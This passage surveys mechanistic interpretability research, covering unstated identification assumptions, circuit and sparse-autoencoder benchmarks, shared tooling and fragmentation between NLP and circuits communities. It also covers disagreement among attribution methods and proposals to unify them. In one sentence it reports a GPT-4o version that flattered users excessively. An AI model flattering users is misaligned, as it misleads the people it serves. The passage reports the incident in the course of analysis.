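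Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, examined the identification assumptions that authors left unstated. An identification assumption is a condition that must be true for an experiment to establish a causal claim. For example, suppose replacing one head's activation changes the model's answer. Concluding that the head's usual pathway is responsible requires assuming that the replacement did not activate a normally dormant pathway. Someone who wants to reuse the claim on a new model needs to know about this assumption, because the dormant pathway may exist in one model and not in the other.

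They first read ten prominent papers on circuits, sparse autoencoders, causal abstraction and probing. None had a section stating its identification assumptions, although six discussed some of them. None included a test that could have shown an assumption false, though three examined how sensitive their conclusions were. Five offered a score, such as faithfulness, as causal support without separating it from the assumptions.

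A second audit covered 30 papers and again found no such section. But its two coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, which were unlikely to reveal a section of the main text. They also often disagreed about whether a paper had partly disclosed its assumptions. They counted 19 or 26 papers that substituted a score for assumptions, depending on how disagreements were resolved. The ten papers are therefore better evidence, even though a single coder judged them and Lin and Liu picked them deliberately. Some of the verdicts are also harsh. Lin and Liu write that Wang and colleagues never engaged with the problem of parallel pathways in GPT-2, but that team had reported backup heads that take over when the main ones are disabled.

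The audit does show that good conferences accepted influential papers without requiring such a section. Lin and Liu propose that conferences add the requirement to their submission checklists. Authors would list each assumption, say what evidence would count against it, and explain how their conclusions would change if it failed. Lin and Liu concede that authors could respond with boilerplate.

### A benchmark for circuits and variables

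Benchmarks are the clearest new incentive for researchers. *MIB* (2025), the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark by Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, has one track for methods that find circuits and another for methods that locate the variables of a high-level algorithm. Its tasks include choosing the right name in a sentence, arithmetic, and multiple-choice questions about colours or school science. It uses four models, ranging from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B.

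For the first track, entrants submit circuits of nine sizes, from 0.1% to 50% of the model. The organisers score the faithfulness of each, with 1 meaning that the circuit prefers the right answer as strongly as the full model does. They then summarise the nine scores in two ways. One measure is the area under the curve of faithfulness against size, where more is better. The other is the area between that curve and 1, where 0 is best. Here is an invented example with three sizes of equal weight:

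| Method | Small | Medium | Large | Average | Average distance from 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| B | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 0.47 |

Method B does better on the first measure and Method A on the second. The first measure is suited to finding the parts that help a model succeed, and the second to explaining what the model does, including its mistakes.

Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report a competition on this benchmark with ten methods from four teams. The new methods often beat the earlier ones, but the winner depended on the measure. Some of the distances from 1 on the private test data were:

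| Method | GPT-2, names | Qwen 2.5, names | Llama 3.1, colour questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| EAP-IG, an earlier method | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| New rules for selecting connections | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.45 |
| Scoring whole paths | 0.02 | 0.57 | not reported |

On GPT-2 alone, the last two methods look equally good and slightly better than EAP-IG. On a second model, path scoring did little better than chance, and the new selection rules showed a weakness on a different task. Results for GPT-2 alone would have shown neither problem. To that extent the benchmark rewards methods that generalise across models and tasks, but entrants could leave out any combination of model and task, and most left out several.

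It gives entrants less reason to find explanations that generalise. They search for a new circuit for each model and task, so a circuit scores no higher if it also works elsewhere. However, the private test for the name task contains names and objects absent from the public data, so it rewards circuits that still work when familiar sentences contain new words. This is much easier than transferring to new wordings, on which many circuits in the previous section failed.

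The competition also rewarded composition, but only of methods. One team used scores from EAP-IG as the starting point for a slower method that learns which connections to remove. On GPT-2's name task, this raised the area under the curve from 1.85 for EAP-IG to 2.37, and averaging the result with three other sets of scores raised it to 2.43. The published comparison does not include the slower method by itself, so it is unclear how much the combination added. Entrants did not have to describe what the parts of a circuit do, so no one was scored on whether such descriptions predict the behaviour of the whole circuit.

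The second track comes closer to testing a description. An entrant claims that a variable, such as the continent of a city, is stored in particular directions at a particular place in the model. The organisers swap the variable's value between two inputs and count how often the output changes as predicted. In every comparison that Arad and colleagues report, sparse autoencoder features scored lower on average than single coordinates of the same activations. For continents in Gemma 2, the features scored 64% and the coordinates 66%, while directions learned from examples of the variable scored 75%.

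Two new methods that add nonlinear steps raised the score for continents in Llama further, from 75% to 83% and 84%. Arad and colleagues warn that sufficiently flexible maps can find variables that the model does not contain, as Sutter and colleagues had shown. A higher score counts on the leaderboard whether it comes from the model or from the map's flexibility, and researchers would need additional controls to tell which.

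### Benchmarks for learned features

*SAEBench* (2025) scores sparse autoencoders on eight kinds of test. They cover how well an autoencoder reconstructs activations, how well automatic descriptions fit its features, how often absorption occurs, and how well a few features serve as a classifier. The rest test interventions, such as removing a misleading cue from a classifier or making a model forget a subject. The main result was that autoencoders that reconstructed activations better did not reliably do better on the other tests. Matryoshka autoencoders, for example, reconstructed activations slightly less well but separated concepts better.

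This gave developers a reason to stop optimising reconstruction alone. However, each score belongs to one trained dictionary, and none of the eight tests checks whether a second training run would find the same features. A developer could therefore score highest with a dictionary whose features nobody else would find. Paulo and Belrose's results on this question were discouraging. The benchmark also doesn't test whether the features combine into a correct account of a longer computation.

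*AxBench* (2025) tests how well methods detect concepts and how well they steer a model, which means making it bring a chosen concept into its answers while still following instructions. Prompting and fine-tuning, which require no knowledge of the model's internals, both beat sparse autoencoders at steering. Interpretability researchers rarely compared their methods with ones from outside the field, and Orgad and colleagues want such comparisons to become standard.

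The ranking partly reflected how people had picked features from the dictionary. When Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, used labelled examples to choose and name the features, sparse autoencoders came close on the same benchmark to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains few parameters. But this method needs labels, and someone with labels could also fine-tune the model, so the result does not make the features a better choice in practice. Researchers have also begun to question the tests, as the title of *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) indicates.

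A good steering score on *AxBench* shows that a method works on the benchmark's concepts and models. A method can score well even if its features don't steer a different model, or if two features have an unpredictable effect when used together. Researchers could test for either property, and the second would be a fairly direct test of composition.

### Shared software

Software can make testing for transfer easier even when nobody demands the test. TransformerLens, which Neel Nanda and Joseph Bloom released in 2022, uses the same names for internal activations across many language models, so researchers can rerun an experiment on another model with few changes. The nnsight library lets them write interventions for a wide range of networks and run them on large remote models. Neuronpedia hosts the results of *SAEBench* alongside its catalogue of features.

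These tools standardise access to models much more than they standardise results. According to *CircuitKIT* (2026), circuit methods still came in separate code repositories with incompatible formats eight years after the complaint. Combining a method for finding circuits with someone else's evaluation required new code for each pair. Five methods for finding circuits, four evaluations and three interventions make 60 combinations, but a common format would need only 12 adapters, one for each item.

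*CircuitKIT* is an attempt to provide such a format. It also points out that each repository fixes its own way of disabling the components outside a circuit, and that changing this choice can reverse the ranking of the methods being compared. Two published scores may therefore disagree even if both programs work perfectly, and better code for handling circuits would not fix this. Preparing suitable pairs of prompts is another bottleneck, and it has kept most circuit research on the same few tasks. Researchers who stay with those tasks can compare their results easily, but they learn little about whether their methods work elsewhere.

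A shared format helps developers of new methods more than it helps people outside the field. Orgad and colleagues note that users still need to know the specialised libraries and the model's internals, so they rarely adopt the methods when something simpler is available.

### The practical turn

In late 2025, Nanda and other researchers at Google DeepMind argued for what they called pragmatic interpretability. Orgad and colleagues summarise this as working on specific problems instead of only trying to reverse-engineer models, and using meaningful stand-in tasks to learn quickly what works.

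The team's earlier comparison of learned features with linear probes shows how a practical test can reward generalising across inputs, because a detector of harmful requests that worked only on familiar jailbreaks would have been useless. Success on a stand-in task may still not carry over to the real problem, and Barez and colleagues list the fidelity of such stand-ins as an open problem.

Practical tests do not specifically reward composition. If one linear probe detects harmful requests, nobody needs to know how the model combines simpler concepts to recognise them. Composition would be useful only for problems that a single measurement cannot solve, such as explaining why a detector fails and deciding which part of the model to change. For now, people with urgent problems can often do without it. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025) gives the example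 of a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users excessively. OpenAI's staff noticed this from the model's behaviour and fixed it by changing the training and the instructions. As far as the public knows, they did not use circuit analysis.

There are counterexamples. Anthropic analysed internal activations as part of its safety audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, so its interpretability researchers had colleagues who depended on their results. Orgad and colleagues propose criteria for practical work that include whether a finding holds across random starts, changes to the input, model designs and model sizes "without requiring rediscovery". This is stricter than any of the benchmarks, which let researchers search again in each model. The criteria do not mention whether explanations compose.

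The practical approach has not replaced the others. In their survey, Barez and colleagues describe it as one of six research directions, alongside an "ambitious" one that aims for a complete account of a model's mechanisms. They also say the field's standards are still evolving.

### The case for leaving researchers alone

More pressure would not necessarily have helped, because interpretability might develop as deep learning did, with researchers finding methods that work long before anyone can explain them. Moshkovitz and colleagues consider this objection but expect more methods to add to the confusion, because interpretability lacks a clear signal of progress. Deep learning had one, since anyone could see that predictions were improving.

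Their reply is persuasive about untested explanations but weaker where a method leads to testable predictions. Elhage and colleagues discovered induction heads in toy models and tested their account without a benchmark or a formal definition of an explanation. Potts adds that the discovery helped other researchers design better state-space models, an alternative to transformers. A reviewer who insisted on large models and practical benefits might have rejected the original work.

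A standard adopted too early can also direct effort at the wrong target. Researchers who competed only on reconstruction would have overlooked Matryoshka autoencoders, and those who compete on finding variables may build maps that compute the variables instead of finding them in the model. This is hard to avoid because a benchmark needs right answers, and nobody knows the true mechanism of an ordinary trained network. InterpBench provides networks with known mechanisms, but methods might succeed on these and fail on networks trained in the usual way.

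In December 2025, David Bau, an interpretability researcher at Northeastern University, defended curiosity-driven research, arguing that nobody can yet tell which techniques will be useful. Potts likewise wants the field to remain "creative" and "chaotic", but also asks for deeper theory, analyses of things people care about, and more concrete improvements to models. Orgad and colleagues accept that exploratory work is necessary and do not ask every paper to show a practical benefit.

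One way to reconcile these aims is to reward tests of transfer separately from discoveries. For its October 2026 meeting, BlackboxNLP introduced a track for short papers that reproduce established results and test them on new models and datasets with proper controls. An accompanying challenge invited researchers to strengthen a published paper's baselines, find out which parts of its method matter, or repeat it with other models, tasks and software, and explicitly welcomed negative results. This lets one team explore a single model and another publish a paper on how far the finding extends. However, BlackboxNLP is a workshop, and research careers usually depend more on the main conferences. The challenge also has no category for testing whether two published explanations can be combined.

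## What fragmentation costs interpretability research

Combining two explanations is harder when the people who produced them use different terms and don't read each other's papers. In 2018, Olah and colleagues blamed this kind of isolation for poor interfaces. Others have since blamed it for repeated work, contradictory explanations and a lack of influence. Whether they are right depends on how divided the field is and whether less division would have prevented these problems.

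### Citations between research areas

The most detailed count covers explainable AI, the broad field that tries to make AI decisions understandable, of which research on network internals is only a part. Cunningham and Greene (2024), in *Knowledge Transfer, Knowledge Gaps, and Knowledge Silos in Citation Networks*, started from an existing collection of 5,119 papers and added any paper that cited, or was cited by, more than one of them. This gave them 20,604 papers with 306,668 citations.

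An algorithm then sorted the papers into research areas by looking for groups with many citations inside the group and few to the outside. Repeating this year by year produced 435 areas, of which 163 had dissolved by 2023. To measure the exchange between two areas, Cunningham and Greene compared the citations between them with the number there could have been:

citation rate from A to B = citations from A to B / (papers in A × papers in B)

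If an area of 50 papers makes 20 citations to an area of 40, the rate is 20/2,000, or 1%.

The five most isolated areas included diagnosing COVID-19 from chest images, research on soil and water, and predicting clicks on web links. Cunningham and Greene also looked for related areas that cite each other less than expected, using a model that predicts the citation rate from how similar two areas are in their texts and in their citations to the rest of the field. Research on counterfactual explanations, which show what change to an input would alter the output, had far fewer links to several areas of computer vision than the model predicted. So did two separate areas that both worked on medical images.

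The study shows that the field is divided, but not that its divisions are unusually deep. The algorithm defines areas by their internal citations, which guarantees some separation, and the study includes no other field for comparison. Even the "isolated" COVID-19 area had citation links with 165 other areas. Data collection ended in November 2023, before much of the research on features and circuits in language models was published.

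*How Does Research Evolve?* (2026) covers a wider area and a slightly later period, 2015 to 2024. Researchers in natural language processing (NLP), machine learning and computer vision cited papers from their own field 2.1 to 2.7 times as often as they would have by choosing at random, and NLP and vision were the most isolated from each other. Random choice is a weak baseline, since researchers have good reason to cite work on their own subject. The gap between NLP and vision matters for interpretability because the circuits approach began with image networks and then moved to language models.

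### Four meanings of "mechanistic"

That move brought two communities into the same subject. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, trace the resulting confusion through four uses of the term "mechanistic interpretability":

| Meaning | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Narrow technical | Research that finds causal mechanisms inside a network |
| Broad technical | Any research on a network's internals |
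| Narrow cultural | Research by members of the mechanistic interpretability community |
| Broad cultural | Any interpretability research, especially on language models |

Suppose an NLP researcher trains a probe to read a sentence's grammar from a model's activations, without changing them. This work is mechanistic under the two broad definitions of the term but not the two narrow ones. If the researcher then intervenes on the activations and finds a causal mechanism, the work also meets the narrow technical definition. It still doesn't meet the narrow cultural definition, because the researcher belongs to a different community.

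NLP researchers were analysing neural language models by 2016 and had their own workshop, BlackboxNLP, from 2018. Olah coined "mechanistic interpretability" around 2020 to distinguish work on circuits from saliency maps, the dominant method in computer vision at the time. This was a new direction for image networks, but when the circuits researchers turned to language models in 2021, NLP researchers were already studying them with similar goals and methods.

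Saphra and Wiegreffe attribute the continuing split to culture more than technique. Many newcomers came from outside NLP, or outside machine learning altogether, because they feared advanced AI could threaten humanity. Until mid-2023 they shared most of their results on blogs, forums and chat servers, and some opposed formal publication in case it helped others build dangerous systems. Many NLP researchers did not know this community existed. Popular introductions to mechanistic interpretability often began their reading lists on language models with work from 2021 or 2022.

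The boundary between mechanistic and other interpretability work was sometimes arbitrary. In a widely used 2022 guide, Neel Nanda classed activation patching as mechanistic but not the paper he credited with the technique. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, two other groups had already applied the technique to neural networks in 2020.

### Repeated work

Research on neurons with several meanings shows how different names can separate similar work. In 2012 Bengio and others studied how features become "entangled" across neurons, and a large literature on disentangling them followed. In 2016 Arora and others described the vectors of ambiguous words as "superpositions" of their meanings. In 2020 *Zoom In* popularised the term "polysemantic" neurons, when "entanglement" was still more common, and discussed the earlier literature only briefly.

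These lines of research partly overlap. Much of the work on entanglement involved training autoencoders so that each unit would represent one factor of variation. Later work used toy models of superposition to study when a network stores more features than it has neurons. Someone who knew both literatures could have saved some effort, but would still have had new questions to ask.

Causal scrubbing, from 2022, more closely resembles earlier work. It tests a hypothesis about a network by swapping activations that the hypothesis treats as equivalent and checking that performance stays the same. For example, if a network that adds three numbers holds x + y at location 1, then moving the value there from a run on (2, 1, 9) into a run on (1, 2, 3) should leave the output at 6, because 2 + 1 equals 1 + 2. Causal abstraction, published in 2021, uses the same kind of swap but also includes swaps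 that are predicted to change the output. Geiger and colleagues later expressed causal scrubbing in terms of their own theory.

Researchers have also had to relearn the need for controls. By 2019, NLP researchers had found that probes could seem to extract more information from random representations than from trained ones. In 2025, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* provided a useful reminder of this by making a similar comparison with randomised copies of BERT.

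These cases probably arose partly because the communities involved used different terms and published in different places. Keyword searches don't solve the problem. *Unboxing the Black Box* reports that a Web of Science search for "mechanistic interpretability" found only 24 papers, and cautions that such searches miss relevant work by people who don't use the term.

Nobody appears to have measured how much effort the field has wasted in this way. The evidence consists of examples that critics chose, and Saphra and Wiegreffe rely partly on complaints posted on social media. In one from 2023, the NLP researcher Yonatan Belinkov objected that a new paper had ignored about five years of work on the same topics. A fast-growing field would probably repeat some work even without separate communities, because so many of its members are new.

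### Terms and measures that do not match

Inconsistent terminology makes results harder to find and compare. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, note that "causal tracing" and "activation patching" often refer to the same analysis, so a search for one term can miss results published under the other. "Faithfulness" is used for several different measures, so two faithfulness scores may not be comparable.

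The same circuit can get different scores depending on which paper's method is used. Suppose a model favours the right answer by a margin of 4 and a circuit favours it by 3. Nainani and colleagues divide the circuit's margin by the model's, which gives 0.75. Arora and colleagues first subtract from both the margin that remains when average activations replace every neuron. If that is 0.5, the score is 2.5/3.5, or 0.71. Rai and colleagues instead subtract a baseline from an altered prompt. If that is −4, the score is 7/8, or 0.88. A reader could mistake these for scores of three different circuits and conclude that the last is the best. Real comparisons are harder still, because the choice of replacement activations also affects the circuit's own margin.

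Fragmentation between communities can't be the main reason for this, since all three teams study circuits in language models and draw on much the same literature. They chose different baselines. No one has counted how many published comparisons would change under a common measure.

### Conflicting explanations for users

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used attribution methods at work. Twenty-two almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results conflict. Nearly all thought the raw scores of different methods could not be compared. They worried about whether the methods picked the same top features, in the same order and with the same sign.

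Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into six measures. Four of them look at the k highest-scoring features. Here are two invented explanations for a refused loan, with k = 3:

| Rank | Explanation A | Explanation B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Debt, against approval | Debt, for approval |
| 2 | Income, for approval | Savings, for approval |
| 3 | Age, for approval | Income, for approval |

Debt and income appear in both lists, so feature agreement is 2/3. Only debt has the same rank, so rank agreement is 1/3. Only income has the same sign, so sign agreement is also 1/3. No feature has both the same rank and the same sign, so signed rank agreement is 0. The other two measures, which apply to any features the user chooses, are the correlation between the two rankings and the share of feature pairs that both explanations put in the same order.

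Krishna and colleagues compared six explanation methods on tables, text and images. One network used seven facts about a criminal defendant to predict whether a commercial tool would rate that person as likely to reoffend. Ten of the 15 pairs of methods ranked these facts in partly opposite orders for multiple defendants. On news articles, most pairs had a rank agreement below 0.1 for the top 11 words. On images, agreement depended on whether the methods scored regions or pixels. The rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored regions, and 0.001 between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored pixels.

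In a further study, 25 graduate students, researchers and practitioners compared pairs of explanations and said which they would rely on. When KernelSHAP conflicted with another method, they chose KernelSHAP 66.7% of the time. In 86% of responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to decide. The researchers had selected examples with various levels of agreement, so the study does not measure how often people encounter such conflicts.

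The conflicts seem to come more from the methods' mathematics than from separate research communities. On the tables, gradients agreed with SmoothGrad, which averages them, and gradient times input agreed with integrated gradients, which also multiplies by the input, but the two pairs consistently disagreed. As Zhang and colleagues explain, earlier work had shown that eight common attribution methods all approximate the model with a simpler function near the input. The methods differ in which nearby inputs they consider and how they measure the fit, so their results can reasonably differ.

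*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* identifies another cause that would remain even in a united field: the evidence may fit more than one explanation. The paper calls this underspecification in predictive methods, such as probes and attribution, and overdetermination in methods that intervene, such as circuit discovery. The earlier network in which two neurons each copy the input is an example of overdetermination.

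Fragmentation may still make it harder for users to choose an attribution technique. The 24 users of attribution in Moshkovitz and colleagues' survey named 16 techniques. A common guide to what each one measures would help them choose, but it would not make the techniques' scores agree.

Some researchers have tried to reconcile the answers that different explanation methods give. In *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*, Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues (2020) derived attribution scores from sets of counterfactual examples. Unlike ordinary attribution, their scores distinguish features that are necessary for a changed outcome from those that are sufficient for it. They found that the two approaches often ranked features differently and called them complementary. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) trains models partly for agreement between explanation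 methods. Users may then see fewer conflicting explanations, but methods that agree can still both be wrong.

### Known flaws in applied research

Cunningham and Greene connect isolation to poor results in two areas. A 2021 review by Roberts and others found that none of the systems for detecting COVID-19 from chest images was fit for clinical use, because of flaws in how their developers had applied machine learning. In atmospheric science, Silva and Keller found that strongly correlated inputs produced explanations that contradicted what scientists know about the underlying processes.

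In the COVID-19 case, experts elsewhere already knew how to avoid many of the mistakes, so better contact with them might have prevented some. But the developers were also rushing during a pandemic, and the review was more about the diagnostic systems than explanations of them. The atmospheric case is harder to blame on fragmentation, because correlated inputs cause trouble for attribution in every field. Specialists could tell an isolated researcher that the problem exists, but not how to remove it.

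Two cases are also not enough to show that isolated areas make more mistakes than well-connected ones. That would require comparing error rates in both, which Cunningham and Greene did not attempt.

### Influence outside the field

Interpretability findings have some influence on other work, at least in NLP, despite the criticism that they change little elsewhere. In *From Insights to Actions*, Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024) built a network of 185,384 papers around two leading NLP conferences and surveyed 138 people. They defined the subject broadly, as interpretability and analysis, including studies of what models can and cannot do as well as research on their internals.

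Most citations to interpretability research came from outside the subfield. A randomly chosen interpretability paper from 2023 had a 57.1% chance of being cited more than a random machine translation paper from the same year. Among survey respondents who worked on other subjects, 60% said interpretability research gave them ideas for their own research. Only nine of the 138 said it did not affect their work at all.

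Interpretability research had a weaker influence on the most prominent systems. Mosbach and colleagues examined the 50 most cited papers from other subfields, many of which introduced popular models or datasets. An automatic citation measure classed 22 of them as highly influenced by at least one interpretability paper. Most survey respondents thought that progress in NLP would have been slower without interpretability research, but not impossible. Respondents who worked on interpretability rated its effect lower than those who didn't.

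When asked what was missing, 25% of those who answered mentioned a big picture or unified understanding, the most common concern. The next most common were practical usefulness, improvements to models and findings that people could act on. Orgad and colleagues blame weak incentives for the lack of practical use. A unified theory would not resolve these practical concerns unless it also helped people build better models.

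Mosbach and colleagues estimated the influence of interpretability research, but not how much of the shortfall in influence comes from fragmentation. No one has estimated the other costs. Their study left out BlackboxNLP, machine-learning conferences and the forums where mechanistic researchers published, so it covers mainly one side of the split that Saphra and Wiegreffe describe.

### Reasons to keep separate communities

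Some of the divisions come from different goals. A rejected loan applicant wants to know which facts counted against them, a developer wants to remove harmful training examples, and a circuits researcher wants to know how a model computes its answer. Zhang and colleagues consider the objection that each line of research is best compared with methods that have similar practical uses. Methods that score training data, for instance, compete with other ways of choosing data, and methods that score components have more in common with pruning, which removes unneeded parts of a network.

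Separate training also gives people different tools. NLP researchers more often use linguistics and formal language theory, while the mechanistic community has been more interested in how components interact. Its work on induction heads explained how pairs of attention heads work together, which Saphra and Wiegreffe recognise as an advance on earlier efforts to describe heads one at a time. They also credit this newer community with popularising the whole subject.

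In a closely connected field, many groups can make the same mistake at once. After Anthropic reported promising results with sparse autoencoders in 2023, many teams began working on them, and Google DeepMind's team later suspected that the field had invested too much in them. Groups with different interests are less likely to abandon the alternatives at the same time.

Independent rediscovery can also confirm a result. If two groups using different methods find neurons with mixed meanings, one in image networks and the other in language models, the finding is less likely to be an artifact of one dataset or tool. This is a reason for separate experiments more than for separate literatures. Two groups that make the same statistical error don't confirm each other, and a confirmation is little use until someone notices that both groups found the same thing.

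### One formula for three kinds of attribution

Zhang and colleagues make the simplest case for unification. They compare methods that score input features, training examples and internal components, and argue that all three ask how much one part contributed to an output. In its most direct form, the shared calculation is:

score of a part = output with the part − output without it

The two-pixel network from the beginning outputs 0.7. Setting the first pixel to zero reduces the output to 0, so the pixel scores 0.7. Setting neuron A to zero has the same effect, so A also scores 0.7. Scoring a training example means removing it, retraining the network and running it on the same image. If the output is then 0.6, the example scores 0.1.

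Researchers in each area have developed similar ways to refine or approximate this calculation:

| Technique | Input features | Training examples | Components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove and compare | Occlusion | Leave one out and retrain | Activation patching |
| Average over combinations | SHAP | Data Shapley | Neuron Shapley |
| Use gradients | Gradient maps | Gradient similarity | Attribution patching |
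| Add curvature | Integrated Hessians | Influence functions | None listed |
| Fit a linear model | LIME | Datamodels | COAR |

Gaps in such a table suggest new methods. Zhang and colleagues propose using curvature for components, and Zhang and Wang did so in 2026 to correct attribution patching. The prediction succeeded, although attribution patching's known errors were reason enough to try curvature without the table. Researchers had also applied ideas from one column to another before anyone drew the table, as when Hanna and others brought integrated gradients into circuit discovery in 2024.

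The common formula hides some important differences. Removing a pixel takes one more run of the network, whereas removing a training example requires retraining the network. The scheme also leaves out sparse autoencoders, which are used to find new parts rather than score given ones. Zhang and colleagues show how the methods relate and list research directions, but they report no experiment in which the unified view outperforms the separate ones.

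### One structure behind four methods

Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, try to explain why several methods work at all. They start from a problem with treating activations as a plain sum of concepts. The sequences 2, 7 and 7, 2 contain the same numbers, so a sum of "2" and "7" cannot distinguish them. Tensor product representations, an older proposal for storing structure in vectors, solve this by multiplying each item, called a filler, by a vector for its position, called a role:

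representation = Σ filler × roleᵀ

Let "2" be (1, 2), "7" be (3, 1), the first position (1, 0) and the second (0, 1). Multiplying every entry of a filler by every entry of its role gives a small grid, and adding the grids gives:

sequence 2, 7: rows (1, 3) and (2, 1)

sequence 7, 2: rows (3, 1) and (1, 2)

The two grids differ, and multiplying the first by the role (0, 1) selects its second column, (3, 1), which is "7". Zhang and McCoy derive four methods from this structure:

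- A linear probe recovers the filler from a chosen role.
- A sparse autoencoder can have one feature for each pairing of filler and role.
- Activation patching exchanges one filler for another in the same role.
- An analogy such as "king − man + woman ≈ queen" works because the unchanged pairings cancel.

They tested this on sequences of six numbers and on sentences of the form "the linguist will see the student". They fitted the structure to a network's activations, then used it to construct a version of each method without training or running it in the usual way. Constructed probes largely matched trained ones. Constructed patches had almost the same effects as real ones in three language models, with correlations above 0.999. Constructed autoencoders usually reconstructed activations slightly less well than trained ones.

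Constructed analogies were at least as accurate as ordinary ones and needed one run of the network instead of three. The approach also suggests that probes for a sentence's subject and object draw on the same stored words, which separate probes would not show. These gains are real but small. Zhang and McCoy specified the fillers and roles themselves and used sentences with a fixed structure, so nobody yet knows whether the approach works on ordinary text.

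### The Standard Interpretable Model

A more ambitious proposal starts from what a user needs. Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026), in *The Standard Interpretable Model*, set three requirements for a model that a person with limited time can understand:

1. The model and the user mean the same thing by each concept.
2. The model's output depends only on those concepts.
3. The model combines the concepts in a way the user can follow.

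Each requirement is expressed as something that must stay unchanged, or change in a set way, when the input changes. For example, enlarging an apple in a photograph should raise the model's score for "size", as it raises the user's. A change that affects none of the concepts, such as a different background, should leave the output alone. Developers can add these conditions to a model's training or build them into its design.

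Barbiero and colleagues use the scheme to compare more than 50 methods from different traditions. No mechanistic method fully meets any of the three requirements. This is a limited criticism of those methods, because the comparison judges every tradition by the aims of one. The requirements concern how a model is built, whereas methods such as circuit analysis describe models that already exist.

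The scheme did lead to a new design. Barbiero and colleagues trained small language models on simple stories with 623 labelled concepts. A model restricted to these concepts had a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) more than ten times that of an ordinary model. The new design adds a second route for information the concepts leave out, and keeps this route from interfering with how the concept route learns. It predicted text better than the three other interpretable designs, and changing a concept affected its output about twice as much as in a model with an unrestricted second route.

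They conclude that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is an artefact of design. The experiment doesn't fully support this, because the new model predicted about as poorly as the model restricted to concepts when the second route was switched off. Its accuracy therefore still depended on information that no concept describes. The design is still the clearest new result from the three proposals. It improves one family of interpretable models but does not combine that family's methods with those of circuit researchers.

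### Whether the communities have converged

Saphra and Wiegreffe already saw signs of unity in 2024. Speakers from NLP appeared at mechanistic meetings, and mechanistic researchers had begun to publish at general machine-learning conferences, though seldom at specialised NLP venues. Many NLP researchers had adopted the label "mechanistic", partly because it attracted students and funders. In 2026, Barez and colleagues wrote that scattered communities had "increasingly converged under this term". Their survey, which Saphra co-authored, traces sparse autoencoders and circuits back to research from before 2000.

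Shared benchmarks and methods are better evidence than a shared name that NLP and circuit research are converging. BlackboxNLP, a workshop that NLP researchers founded, ran its 2025 competition on a benchmark for circuits and causal variables. Circuit researchers also now use gradient-based attribution, which Olah once wanted to distinguish from their work.

This convergence is mostly among people who study the internals of language models. We can infer little from it about researchers who apply explanations in medicine or environmental science, or about the interface designers the 2018 complaint referred to. Zhang and McCoy, and separately Barbiero and colleagues, still described interpretability findings as isolated or fragmented in 2026. No citation study of the field covers the years after 2023, so it is unclear whether researchers who now share a name for their field and some meetings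 also build on each other's results.
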